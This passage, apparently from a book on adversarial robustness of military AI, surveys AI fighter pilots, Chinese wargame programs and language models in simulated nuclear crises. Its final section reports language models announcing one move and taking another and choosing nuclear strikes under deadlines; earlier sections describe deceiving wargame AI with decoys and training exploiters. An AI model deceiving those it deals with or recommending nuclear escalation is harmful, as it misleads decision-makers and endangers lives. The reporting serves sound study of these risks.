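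The attack in this test may not be the most harmful one possible. It makes the drone's situation look as bad as possible, which may only make the drone more careful. Tekgul and colleagues found that in robot-control tasks, attacks that lower a network's estimate of its prospects need much larger changes to work, because a lower estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a worse action. A more dangerous attacker might make a nearby drone look far away.

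*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a model of which parts of the situation an opponent can really change and which it can only misreport. A commander built this way might send a scout to check a suspicious report before moving its tanks.

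## AI fighter pilots in simulation and in the air

The AI pilot that won the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020 beat an experienced US Air Force pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). The simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position, so it never had to deal with false reports. The human pilot had only those five fights, about ten minutes in all, to look for a weakness.

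### The contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. They were the first step in the Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to major defence contractors, spent less than a year training their agents.

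The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the three-day final, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The competing agents fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second. The top four then played a knockout round. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and Lockheed Martin 16–4 before facing the human pilot. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

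Both sides flew simulated F-16s armed only with a simplified gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within one degree of an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, give the damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet as

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

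so a shot from 500 feet did five times as much damage per second as one from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it flew below 1,000 feet, a limit called the hard deck.

When two aircraft fly straight at each other, the distance is the same for both, so each does damage at the same rate while it is on target, and the one that holds its aim longer wins. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at once, attacked head-on and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that Heron's and Lockheed's agents often hit each other, but Lockheed's let its aim slip for fractions of a second. He attributed Heron's win to smoother flying, since its agent adjusted the controls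 about 10 times a second, compared with 50 for Lockheed's.

### A league of 102 agents

Heron trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks in billions of simulated dogfights. Falco's opponents came from a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Bell said this variety made Falco robust enough to beat every opponent it faced, including the human.

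The results fit that explanation but do not test it, because there was no comparison with an agent trained without the league. Lockheed's agent, which trained against itself and 30 other opponents, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, so a perfect score against a human did not require a league as large as Heron's. The Street Fighter agents showed that training in a league does not guarantee that an agent is hard to exploit.

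Pope and colleagues provide some evidence that an agent's results depended on its opponent. Lockheed's agent switched between three networks. One tried to get behind the opponent, one took aggressive shots from any direction, and one shot more conservatively. No single network was best against every opponent, and the combination did better than any of them alone.

Before the final, the Lockheed team tested this combination in 100 bouts against each of three opponents. The combination lost 26 of its bouts against the conservative shooter flying alone. Some of those losses may have been unavoidable, because many bouts started with one side at a disadvantage. But the team had not trained the conservative shooter to exploit the combination, so an opponent trained to do so might well have won more often.

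### What the simulator gave the agents

The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, and Falco's accurate shooting depended on this information. A real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position from sensors such as radar. At 3,000 feet, an error of about 52 feet in that estimate can shift the aim by one degree, which could be enough to miss. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed much of what the simulator gave the agents, but no human can respond to exact numbers ten times a second.

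Falco's close head-on attacks would also have broken US training rules, which keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on gun shots. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, said both aircraft routinely violated these limits. The limits would not apply in war, so breaking them does not make the tactic unrealistic. But Banger told Aviation Week that following the limits in training builds habits, and that the agent exploited a human pilot's discomfort with such close passes. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may also fly into the debris.

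Falco risked only losing the bout. Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the agent would take a head-on pass if it calculated a 51% chance of a kill. That is sensible in a contest scored by wins, but an air force that repeatedly took those odds could lose almost as many aircraft as it shot down. It might accept that rate for cheap drones. Banger said an autonomous aircraft would be welcome to take such shots in a real war.

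### The pilot's last attempt

Banger began with tactics like those taught to F-16 pilots and lost quickly at the merge, the point where the two aircraft first pass each other. In the fifth bout, Banger manoeuvred sharply out of the plane of the fight to survive the early passes, then took the fight down towards the hard deck.

The plan might have worked against Heron's earlier agents, which Bell said had flown into the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had since focused on fixing this fault, and Falco stayed above the limit. Banger survived longer than before but still lost, and did not fire a shot in any of the five bouts. The plan resembles the first attack on the simulated runner, which won by making the victim fall over.

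Five defeats are weak evidence of what a prepared opponent could do. If the bouts were independent, a pilot with a 20% chance of winning each would still lose all five about a third of the time. Even a pilot with a 45% chance would lose all five about one time in twenty. Banger's chances may also have changed over the match, because the rules let the pilot learn between bouts but kept the agent fixed. By comparison, the public needed hundreds of games to beat OpenAI Five for the first time.

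Pope and colleagues also found that running the same network on a different type of graphics chip changed its outputs by about a millionth, and that these differences sometimes grew enough during a bout to turn a win into a loss. They made the results more consistent by cutting off the later decimal places. A useful test of Falco would have given a pilot, or a trained exploiter, thousands of bouts against a frozen copy.

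### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022, the programme began flying AI agents in the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test flight software. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when an agent fought a human pilot in another F-16. Two pilots sat in the X-62A for safety. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they never had to take control from the AI. Some fights began head-on, and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

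Officials said the agents performed well but refused to say how many fights they won or lost, citing national security. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, said the main purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video in which the agency says the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. If those norms included the usual training limits, the agents could not have used the close head-on passes that beat Banger.

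Hefron also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that did not enforce the aircraft's structural limits. Some of those wins may therefore have involved manoeuvres that would damage a real F-16. The team added the limits before the live dogfights.

Even the secret score would not measure how easily an enemy could exploit the agents. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains that the agents received the opponent's data directly instead of working it out from sensors, and that the X-62A tests did not include non-cooperative adversaries. In war, an enemy aircraft would not report its position, and its pilot might have studied the agent beforehand.

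Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, told Defense One that the engineers could switch versions of an agent in the air between fights. This could make the agent harder to exploit, because an opponent who had prepared for one version might face another. But versions trained in similar ways may share a weakness, as successive KataGo networks did.

By April 2026, the X-62A was flying with a real sensor. An infrared pod tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but does not report that the T-38 tried to escape or fight back. Using a real sensor removes one of the simulator's main advantages, but it also gives an enemy the chance to deceive the sensor, for example with a decoy.

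In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, with a human pilot able to take over by flipping a switch. The announcement includes no combat results. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of war. The next tests will involve several aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

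### A drone fight in China

Around the time of the early X-62A flights, researchers at a military aerodynamics centre in Sichuan reported that an AI had beaten a human in a real aerial dogfight. FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* describes their paper. The aircraft were two small fixed-wing drones, one flown by the AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI gained the advantage in about 90 seconds.

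During the fight, the human put the drone into a steep dive, hoping that the AI would follow and crash, but the AI waited for the drone to pull up and then attacked. Banger had tried a similar trick against Falco, which also avoided it. These failures suggest that the most obvious way to make an AI pilot defeat itself does not always work, though both humans were improvising.

FLYING describes only one fight and gives no overall win rate. The human was also at a disadvantage, because someone flying from the ground cannot look around from a cockpit or feel the aircraft move. The fight is evidence that an AI can dogfight with a real aircraft, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often the AI would win or whether a practised opponent could beat it.

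### Teams of aircraft and the missing test

Recent research has moved from single aircraft to teams. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained simulated teams of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks. Each aircraft type had three flying policies, one each for attacking, manoeuvring into position and escaping. A commander policy chose which one each aircraft used.

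The flying policies trained in four stages. They first fought a simple opponent that flew to random points, then one that pursued them, and then themselves. In the final stage, which the researchers call league-play, each fought opponents chosen at random from the third-stage policies. Unlike AlphaStar's league, this one had no exploiters that kept searching for weaknesses. The F-16 attack policy won 64% of its fights against its own third-stage version and lost 15%.

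The researchers then tested whole teams in 1,000 fights at each team size. For comparison, they trained a single network without the separate flying policies or the staged training. The remaining fights in the table were draws.

| Aircraft on each side | Commander and flying policies: wins / losses | Single network: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% / 7% | 0% / 98% |
| 5 | 87% / 9% | 0% / 95% |
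| 10 | 83% / 11% | 0% / 94% |

The difference is large, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the league contributed. The opponents also used the same three kinds of flying policy that the commander had trained against, only with more attacking and less escaping. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that relying on fixed flying policies may make the system less adaptable in new situations.

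*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, also combines a curriculum with league training. It uses a simpler simulation in which aircraft stay at one altitude and have perfect information.

No air-combat agent, including Falco, the X-62A agents and the newer teams, is known to have been tested against an opponent trained specifically to exploit it. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret. Without results from such a test, high win rates show only that the agents beat the opponents their developers chose.

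An enemy could not normally practise against a copy of a secret air-combat AI, so it would have to train similar agents and hope that attacks that beat them also work against the real one. JSBSim, the flight simulator used in both the AlphaDogfight Trials and the 2025 team experiments, is free. Nobody knows how well such attacks would transfer between air-combat agents.

Testing the published agents would be much easier. Selmonaj and colleagues have released their code, and each stage of their training took at most about 30 hours on one 32-core processor, so another group could train an exploiter against the finished team.

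## Human–machine wargames in China

Chinese researchers have held contests between people and wargame programs since 2017. As in the simulated dogfights between AI and human pilots, the programs have won clearly, but the published scores come from only a few games.

The Chinese name for such contests is *renji duikang*, usually translated as human–machine confrontation. The term covers matches between people and AI in any game. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation have turned these matches into a research method, in which they pick a game that people still play better than computers and use it to develop and test better decision-making techniques. In a 2021 survey, Yin and colleagues suggest that the first contest of this kind was the Turing test, proposed in 1950 to judge whether a machine has human intelligence.

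After AI reached the top league of StarCraft II players, the field needed a new challenge. In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (2023), Yin, Zhao and colleagues argue that wargames should be that challenge. They hope the resulting programs will also offer commanders a variety of complete plans.

China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* points out that China has not fought a war since 1979, so few officers in its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have combat experience. *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, describes wargames as one of the PLA's substitutes for that experience and says some PLA scientists and strategists hope AI will eventually help commanders plan and make decisions in war.

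### Prophet and the national contests

The Institute's program Prophet 1.0 debuted in September 2017 at a forum at the PLA's National Defence University. It beat human teams 7–1 without human help, and beat leading teams 3–1 in December. China Brief took both scores from Chinese news reports and does not say how much the teams had practised.

If Prophet had been only as strong as its opponents, it would have won at least seven games out of eight about 4% of the time, and at least three out of four about 31% of the time. The first result is therefore fairly good evidence that Prophet was stronger than those teams, while the second adds little. In April 2018, a program called Xiao Yi reportedly beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University 6–2. A program only as strong as its opponents would do at least that well about 14% of the time.

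Later contests let outside developers enter their own programs, which played against both people and each other. ISW reports that thousands of military and civilian students take part in wargaming competitions every year. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (張, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, reports that the ninth national competition, in 2025, included events for human–machine teams and a challenge for algorithms.

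The Institute also runs an online platform where programs can play people, other programs or mixed teams. Yin and colleagues name two programs open to challengers, one from the Institute and one from the PLA's Information Engineering University. Most programs in the Chinese contests follow hand-written rules based on the tactics of experienced players, partly because developers can adapt such rules to new scenarios. An open platform could let people practise against a fixed program until they find a weakness, as the public did with OpenAI Five, but Yin and colleagues report no results of this kind.

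### AlphaWar and the virtual commander

AlphaWar, another of the Institute's programs, learned by imitating examples and then by self-play. Yin and colleagues report in a single sentence that it passed a Turing test in 2020 while playing against expert players. Chen adds in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that some experienced military strategists played with or against AlphaWar for many rounds without recognising it as a machine.

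The Institute's paper does not give the number of judges, games or wrong guesses, so it is hard to know how convincing the test was. Passing for a person also does not show that AlphaWar played well. At a test event, players and experts scored AlphaWar on five abilities and compared it with the top-ranked human player. Chen reports that it trailed the best humans in coordinating units and using weapons.

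A program that plays like a human is a useful opponent for training officers, but it isn't necessarily hard to exploit. Like AlphaStar, AlphaWar may have had little practice against strange strategies.

A project at the National Defence University imitates people more closely. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, describes a "virtual commander" that copies a human commander's experience, way of thinking, personality and flaws. It has supreme command in simulated wars involving every branch of the PLA, but only inside a laboratory at the university's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. China does not allow AI to lead its armed forces, and only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise them. The team, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, described the project in a Chinese journal in May 2024.

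The headline's claim of a world first is doubtful because Prophet commanded simulated forces without human help in 2017. A program that copies one person's habits may be easier to predict, and therefore to exploit, than one that only tries to win.

### How wargames differ from Go and StarCraft

Yin and colleagues compare wargames with games in which AI has beaten top players. The wargames are computer simulations with two sides, red and blue.

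| Feature | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long series of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strategies that beat each other in cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation between units | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance with high stakes | No | No | No | Yes |

Poker is marked "no" in the last row, even though its cards are dealt at random, because Yin and colleagues count only chance that affects the result of an attack.

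StarCraft's designers keep its three races about equally strong, but wargame scenarios often give one side an advantage. When the two sides fight over key points on the map, for example, red usually has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. This imbalance is a problem for self-play, which usually trains both sides the same way and relies on them improving together. If red keeps losing, it may learn little about what works, and blue then gets little practice against good opponents.

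Unequal sides also make win rates harder to interpret. Suppose blue would win 70% of games if both sides played perfectly. A blue program that wins 60% of its games against some opponent wins more often than it loses, but still ten percentage points less than perfect play would guarantee. Nobody knows the perfect-play win rate for a large wargame scenario, so a fair contest should at least have the players swap sides.

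The other difference is chance. Most attacks in StarCraft do a fixed amount of damage, but in these wargames dice affect the result of every attack. The same shot may destroy a squad, pin it down or do nothing. A destroyed unit never returns, and in games between experts, losing one often means losing the game. A good order can therefore lead to defeat and a bad one to victory, so a learning program needs many games to tell them apart.

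Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved either problem for wargames. Two of the learning experiments they cite avoided unequal sides by using symmetrical battles. One set tanks against tanks, and the other gave each side both tanks and infantry vehicles.

They also doubt that the weaker side should aim for equilibrium play, because such play is cautious. They suggest starting from an equilibrium and then adapting to exploit the opponent's mistakes. As in poker, this would probably make the program itself easier to exploit.

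### What current methods cannot do

Programs with hand-written rules are limited by the human knowledge behind them. Yin and colleagues say such programs react rigidly and are poor at judging an enemy's intentions when information is uncertain. Learning programs may discover new tactics, but they need a lot of computation. They also struggle with teamwork, because units take different amounts of time to carry out orders. Most methods for crediting individual units with a success assume all units act in step.

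Unexpected events are another difficulty. A strategy trained without them can fail when a bridge collapses, the weather turns bad or reinforcements arrive that were not in the scenario. Yin and colleagues found little research on this.

They also criticize the usual measures of a program's strength. Even an extended version of Elo that can represent cycles depends on the order of the matches and the choice of reference programs. To make progress, they propose two smaller problems. In one, each side places its forces without knowing the enemy's plan, and the computer then decides the battle automatically. In the other, units that act at different speeds must fight together on a small map.

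These criticisms mainly concern weak play and poor adaptation. They don't show how much a program would lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

The same Chinese journal published two related papers in 2025. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame*, study language models as wargame players. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable wargame situation prediction method based on heterogeneous graph neural networks*, try to forecast the course of a wargame in a way that people can understand.

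### New standards for testing

On 27 November 2025, the China Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, published several standards for wargaming. CICC's *Technical requirements for algorithms and models of intelligent wargaming systems* (2025) covers testing. Its drafters include researchers from the Institute of Automation and PLA institutions, but the uses it lists are defence education, emergency rescue and business games.

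Under the standard, developers first create more than 100 test cases for each level of combat intensity. They then add disturbances such as hidden enemy units and lost messages, followed by extreme combinations such as electronic jamming while supplies are cut off, to find where the program breaks down. Next, the program plays wargames with people, and military experts score its key decisions. Finally, developers compare the program with rule-based programs, established learning methods and human experts.

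Developers measure robustness by comparing the program's results with full information to its results under interference. For example, if it captures 80% of key positions normally and 60% when its messages go missing, the drop is 20 percentage points. They test training stability separately, by making 20% of the training labels wrong and measuring how much performance falls.

This examination is much broader than a few matches against people, but much of it tests resistance to accidents. Random errors may do little harm, as the Atari experiments showed, while an attacker would choose the most damaging ones. Under the standard, programs should tolerate adversarial behaviour and handle deception, but the evaluation procedure does not include training an opponent against the finished program.

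The tools for such a test may already exist. CICC's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), which the Institute of Automation proposed, calls for a mode in which programs play at high speed on a local computer. Developers could use it to train an exploiter against a frozen copy of their own program.

### Deceiving a wargame AI

Some Chinese military authors are openly cautious about AI. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the PLA's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities comparable to a human's, would create an "artificial intelligence fog" on the battlefield. They attribute this to AGI's unpredictability and opacity, and to people's lack of experience in using it. They also warn that its accurate predictions could make commanders overconfident, and want it to remain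 under human control. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargame, but the article is about future systems and reports no tests of existing wargame programs.

In the Taiwanese navy journal, 張, a former army colonel, treats the Chinese programs as a more immediate threat. 張 writes that Prophet can work out where hidden units are even when jamming has left gaps in the data. That ability would be dangerous for Taiwan's navy, which plans to survive an attack partly by moving and hiding its ships.

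張 proposes defeating these systems with false data. Electronic-warfare equipment would imitate the heat, sound and radio signals of real forces, and contradictory information would lead the AI to misjudge the situation. Camouflage that changes with its surroundings would confuse image recognition and make it harder to combine reports from different sensors.

The article reports no experiment and relies mostly on press reports and other secondary sources. Prophet's 7–1 win does not show that it can find hidden ships, especially since the early Chinese contests seem to have focused on land warfare. 張 also attributes AlphaWar to the company DataExa, but the Institute of Automation describes it as its own work. 張 may have confused two products with the same name.

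The proposal also combines two kinds of attack. A decoy can mislead a trained program during a battle, but 張 says the false data would also cause overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. That would require the program to be trained on the false data, and the article does not explain how Taiwan would make this happen.

The experiments on a simulated commander in StarCraft II support the general idea that false inputs can make an AI give bad orders. But those attackers could use the network's weights to calculate the false inputs, which Taiwan's navy presumably could not do with a secret Chinese system. The navy would also have to know that the PLA was relying on such a program.

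張's best argument is that the PLA has little real combat data, so its programs may have learned habits that work only in simulations. A real battle would then contain many unfamiliar situations, and deception could add more. This is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect. But the programs may also learn to expect deception. 張 describes another Chinese program, Battle Skull II, using decoys in a simulated sea battle to make its opponent waste ammunition.

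張 also recommends that Taiwan build its own AI wargaming platform, which could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could train several programs on it, add decoys to their sensor reports and compare their losses with those of human players given the same reports. If people lost just as heavily, the decoys would be exploiting a weakness in the sensors rather than one specific to the AI.

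## Language models in simulated nuclear and military crises

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play wargames without the hand-written rules or practice games that the Chinese programs relied on. They first learn to predict the next word from a vast collection of text, and their developers then train them to follow instructions.

A language model that nobody trained to win a particular wargame may lose because it plays badly. But its choices also change with the wording of the situation and the goals and messages it receives, and an opponent may be able to influence some of these.

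### How a language model plays

Researchers write a prompt that describes the crisis, the goals and forces of the country the model plays, and what has happened so far. The model replies with a move, either from a list or in its own words. A referee, which may be fixed rules, a person or another language model, works out the consequences. These go into the next prompt.

The model picks each word of its reply at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, but at the usual setting of 1, the same prompt can lead to different moves.

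Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, in a 14-turn game. On each turn, every country wrote its private reasoning, sent messages and chose up to three other actions from a list that ran from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 acted as referee and summarised the consequences, while fixed rules updated figures such as military capacity.

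To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level $x$ a score of $2^x - 4$. A de-escalating action scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60, so 30 de-escalating actions offset one nuclear attack. In games that began without conflict, the average score per country per turn was 20.9 for GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2 and 4.4 for Llama 2. Llama 2's low score is misleading because the model took fewer than half as many actions as GPT-3.5, and a slightly larger share of its actions were violent.

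GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear attacks in about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose them in about 7% of its actions. Escalation was also hard to predict, since the escalation scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn.

### Comparing models with experts

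Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with their models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three language models played the same game, simulating whole teams. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts chose it for 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the models and experts behave alike.

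The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict, so steering the models would have required experimentation. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Asking a model to simulate a longer discussion within the team also led to more aggressive choices. But describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference.

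### Different answers to the same question

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used the Taiwan crisis again but let the models answer in their own words. They drew 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair using BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. If $B(a_i, a_j)$ is the BERTScore of two answers, the inconsistency of the whole set is the average over its 190 pairs:

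$$\frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - B(a_i, a_j)\big)$$

On the scale used to compare texts, identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts usually score about 1. To calibrate the scale, the researchers altered sample texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ in meaning. By this standard, all five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave inconsistent advice.

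The researchers then wrote 20 versions of the prompt that meant the same thing, and set the temperature to zero for the four OpenAI models. The answers still differed, about as much as repeated answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2, or less for GPT-4. Harmless rewording therefore changed the answers much less than the randomness at the models' usual temperature of 1 did.

Two answers can receive a high score without conflicting. One pair from GPT-4 scored 0.73, although a president could follow both answers at once. Both recommended talks through the United Nations. One also proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer, while the other proposed buying automated defences and allowing the use of flares.

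Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight newer models about 76 crises, repeating each question five times with the options in random order. A model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. All five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

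### Payne's nuclear tournament

The best-known of these experiments comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 preprint by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders in matches between two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six matches, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

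On every turn, each model went through three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, it assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
3. In the decision phase, it announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which could be different.

Both models acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number up to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the match. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made them more severe than the model had intended.

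At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, in 95% of the matches. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys cities. The 95% figure may slightly overstate actual strikes, because Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards as tactical use, and two of the higher actions are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated.

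None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules explain at least part of it, because a side that concedes while its opponent presses on loses territory. The prompts also discouraged concessions. One included a warning that the country would lose its allies if it backed down, and another described a first strike as the only way to prevent destruction.

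### The effect of a deadline

Nine matches had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. The table excludes matches in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

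Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back while its opponents escalated and took territory, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every match that had a deadline. In a contest for mineral deposits, its reasoning on the last turn was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. Payne suggests that the model's safety training sets a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit.

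The deadline may not be the only cause because, as Payne acknowledges, the matches with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the first-strike crisis. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

### Deception and reading the opponent

Payne reports that the models tried to deceive each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once nuclear weapons were involved, Claude went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases. GPT-5.2 matched its announcements 75% of the time overall, and Gemini only 50%.

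The opponent saw each announcement only after the turn, alongside the action itself, so a false announcement could affect only its expectations about later turns. Claude's honesty at low levels may have built up trust, as Payne argues, but its opponents could also see how often it broke its word at higher levels. They failed to adjust, perhaps more because they misread that record than because Claude was cunning.

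The models usually predicted each other fairly well. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's action 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. They made their worst mistakes when an opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. In one match, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the match.

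Gemini made the same mistake in two other matches. It wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might hide a real attack, but still forecast a milder action. In effect, GPT-5.2 used its reputation for restraint to surprise its opponents, though there is no evidence that it built that reputation for this purpose.

### Why do the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (April 2026) that such games provide information about language models, not people. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, which requires human players. Payne's claims are mostly about what he calls machine psychology, so the disagreement is largely over whether the results also test theories of how states behave.

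Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to calm a crisis or end a nuclear war. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 and said that it needed testing.

Another team offered a different explanation in War on the Rocks, suggesting that escalation comes from the goals of the game and not from the model's disposition. In its game, models played two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. They found ways out of the crisis even after the team gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the team then ordered that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. But the team ran each version only a few times. In the first two versions, unlike in Payne's game, the players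 had no set goals and wrote their own moves, and the team says it does not know which difference mattered.

Tests of GPT-5.2 support the view that the game matters a great deal. In one test, from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises a country on the last move of a contest it is supposed to win. The country can launch nuclear weapons without risk of retaliation, and launching guarantees victory.

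| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move, instructed to win, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Full match with a deadline | 100% of matches |
| Payne | Full match without a deadline | 17% of matches |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, no winner | Under 2% of answers |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a full match. Even so, they differ too much for a single figure to describe how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

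However, a model's goal does not fully explain whether it launches. Touchent also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt in which its country was already winning, and told it which language to reason in. With the same goal and rules, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims, which would fit the idea that training texts influence a model's decisions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in this situation when the prompt itself was in French, so Japan's history cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language.

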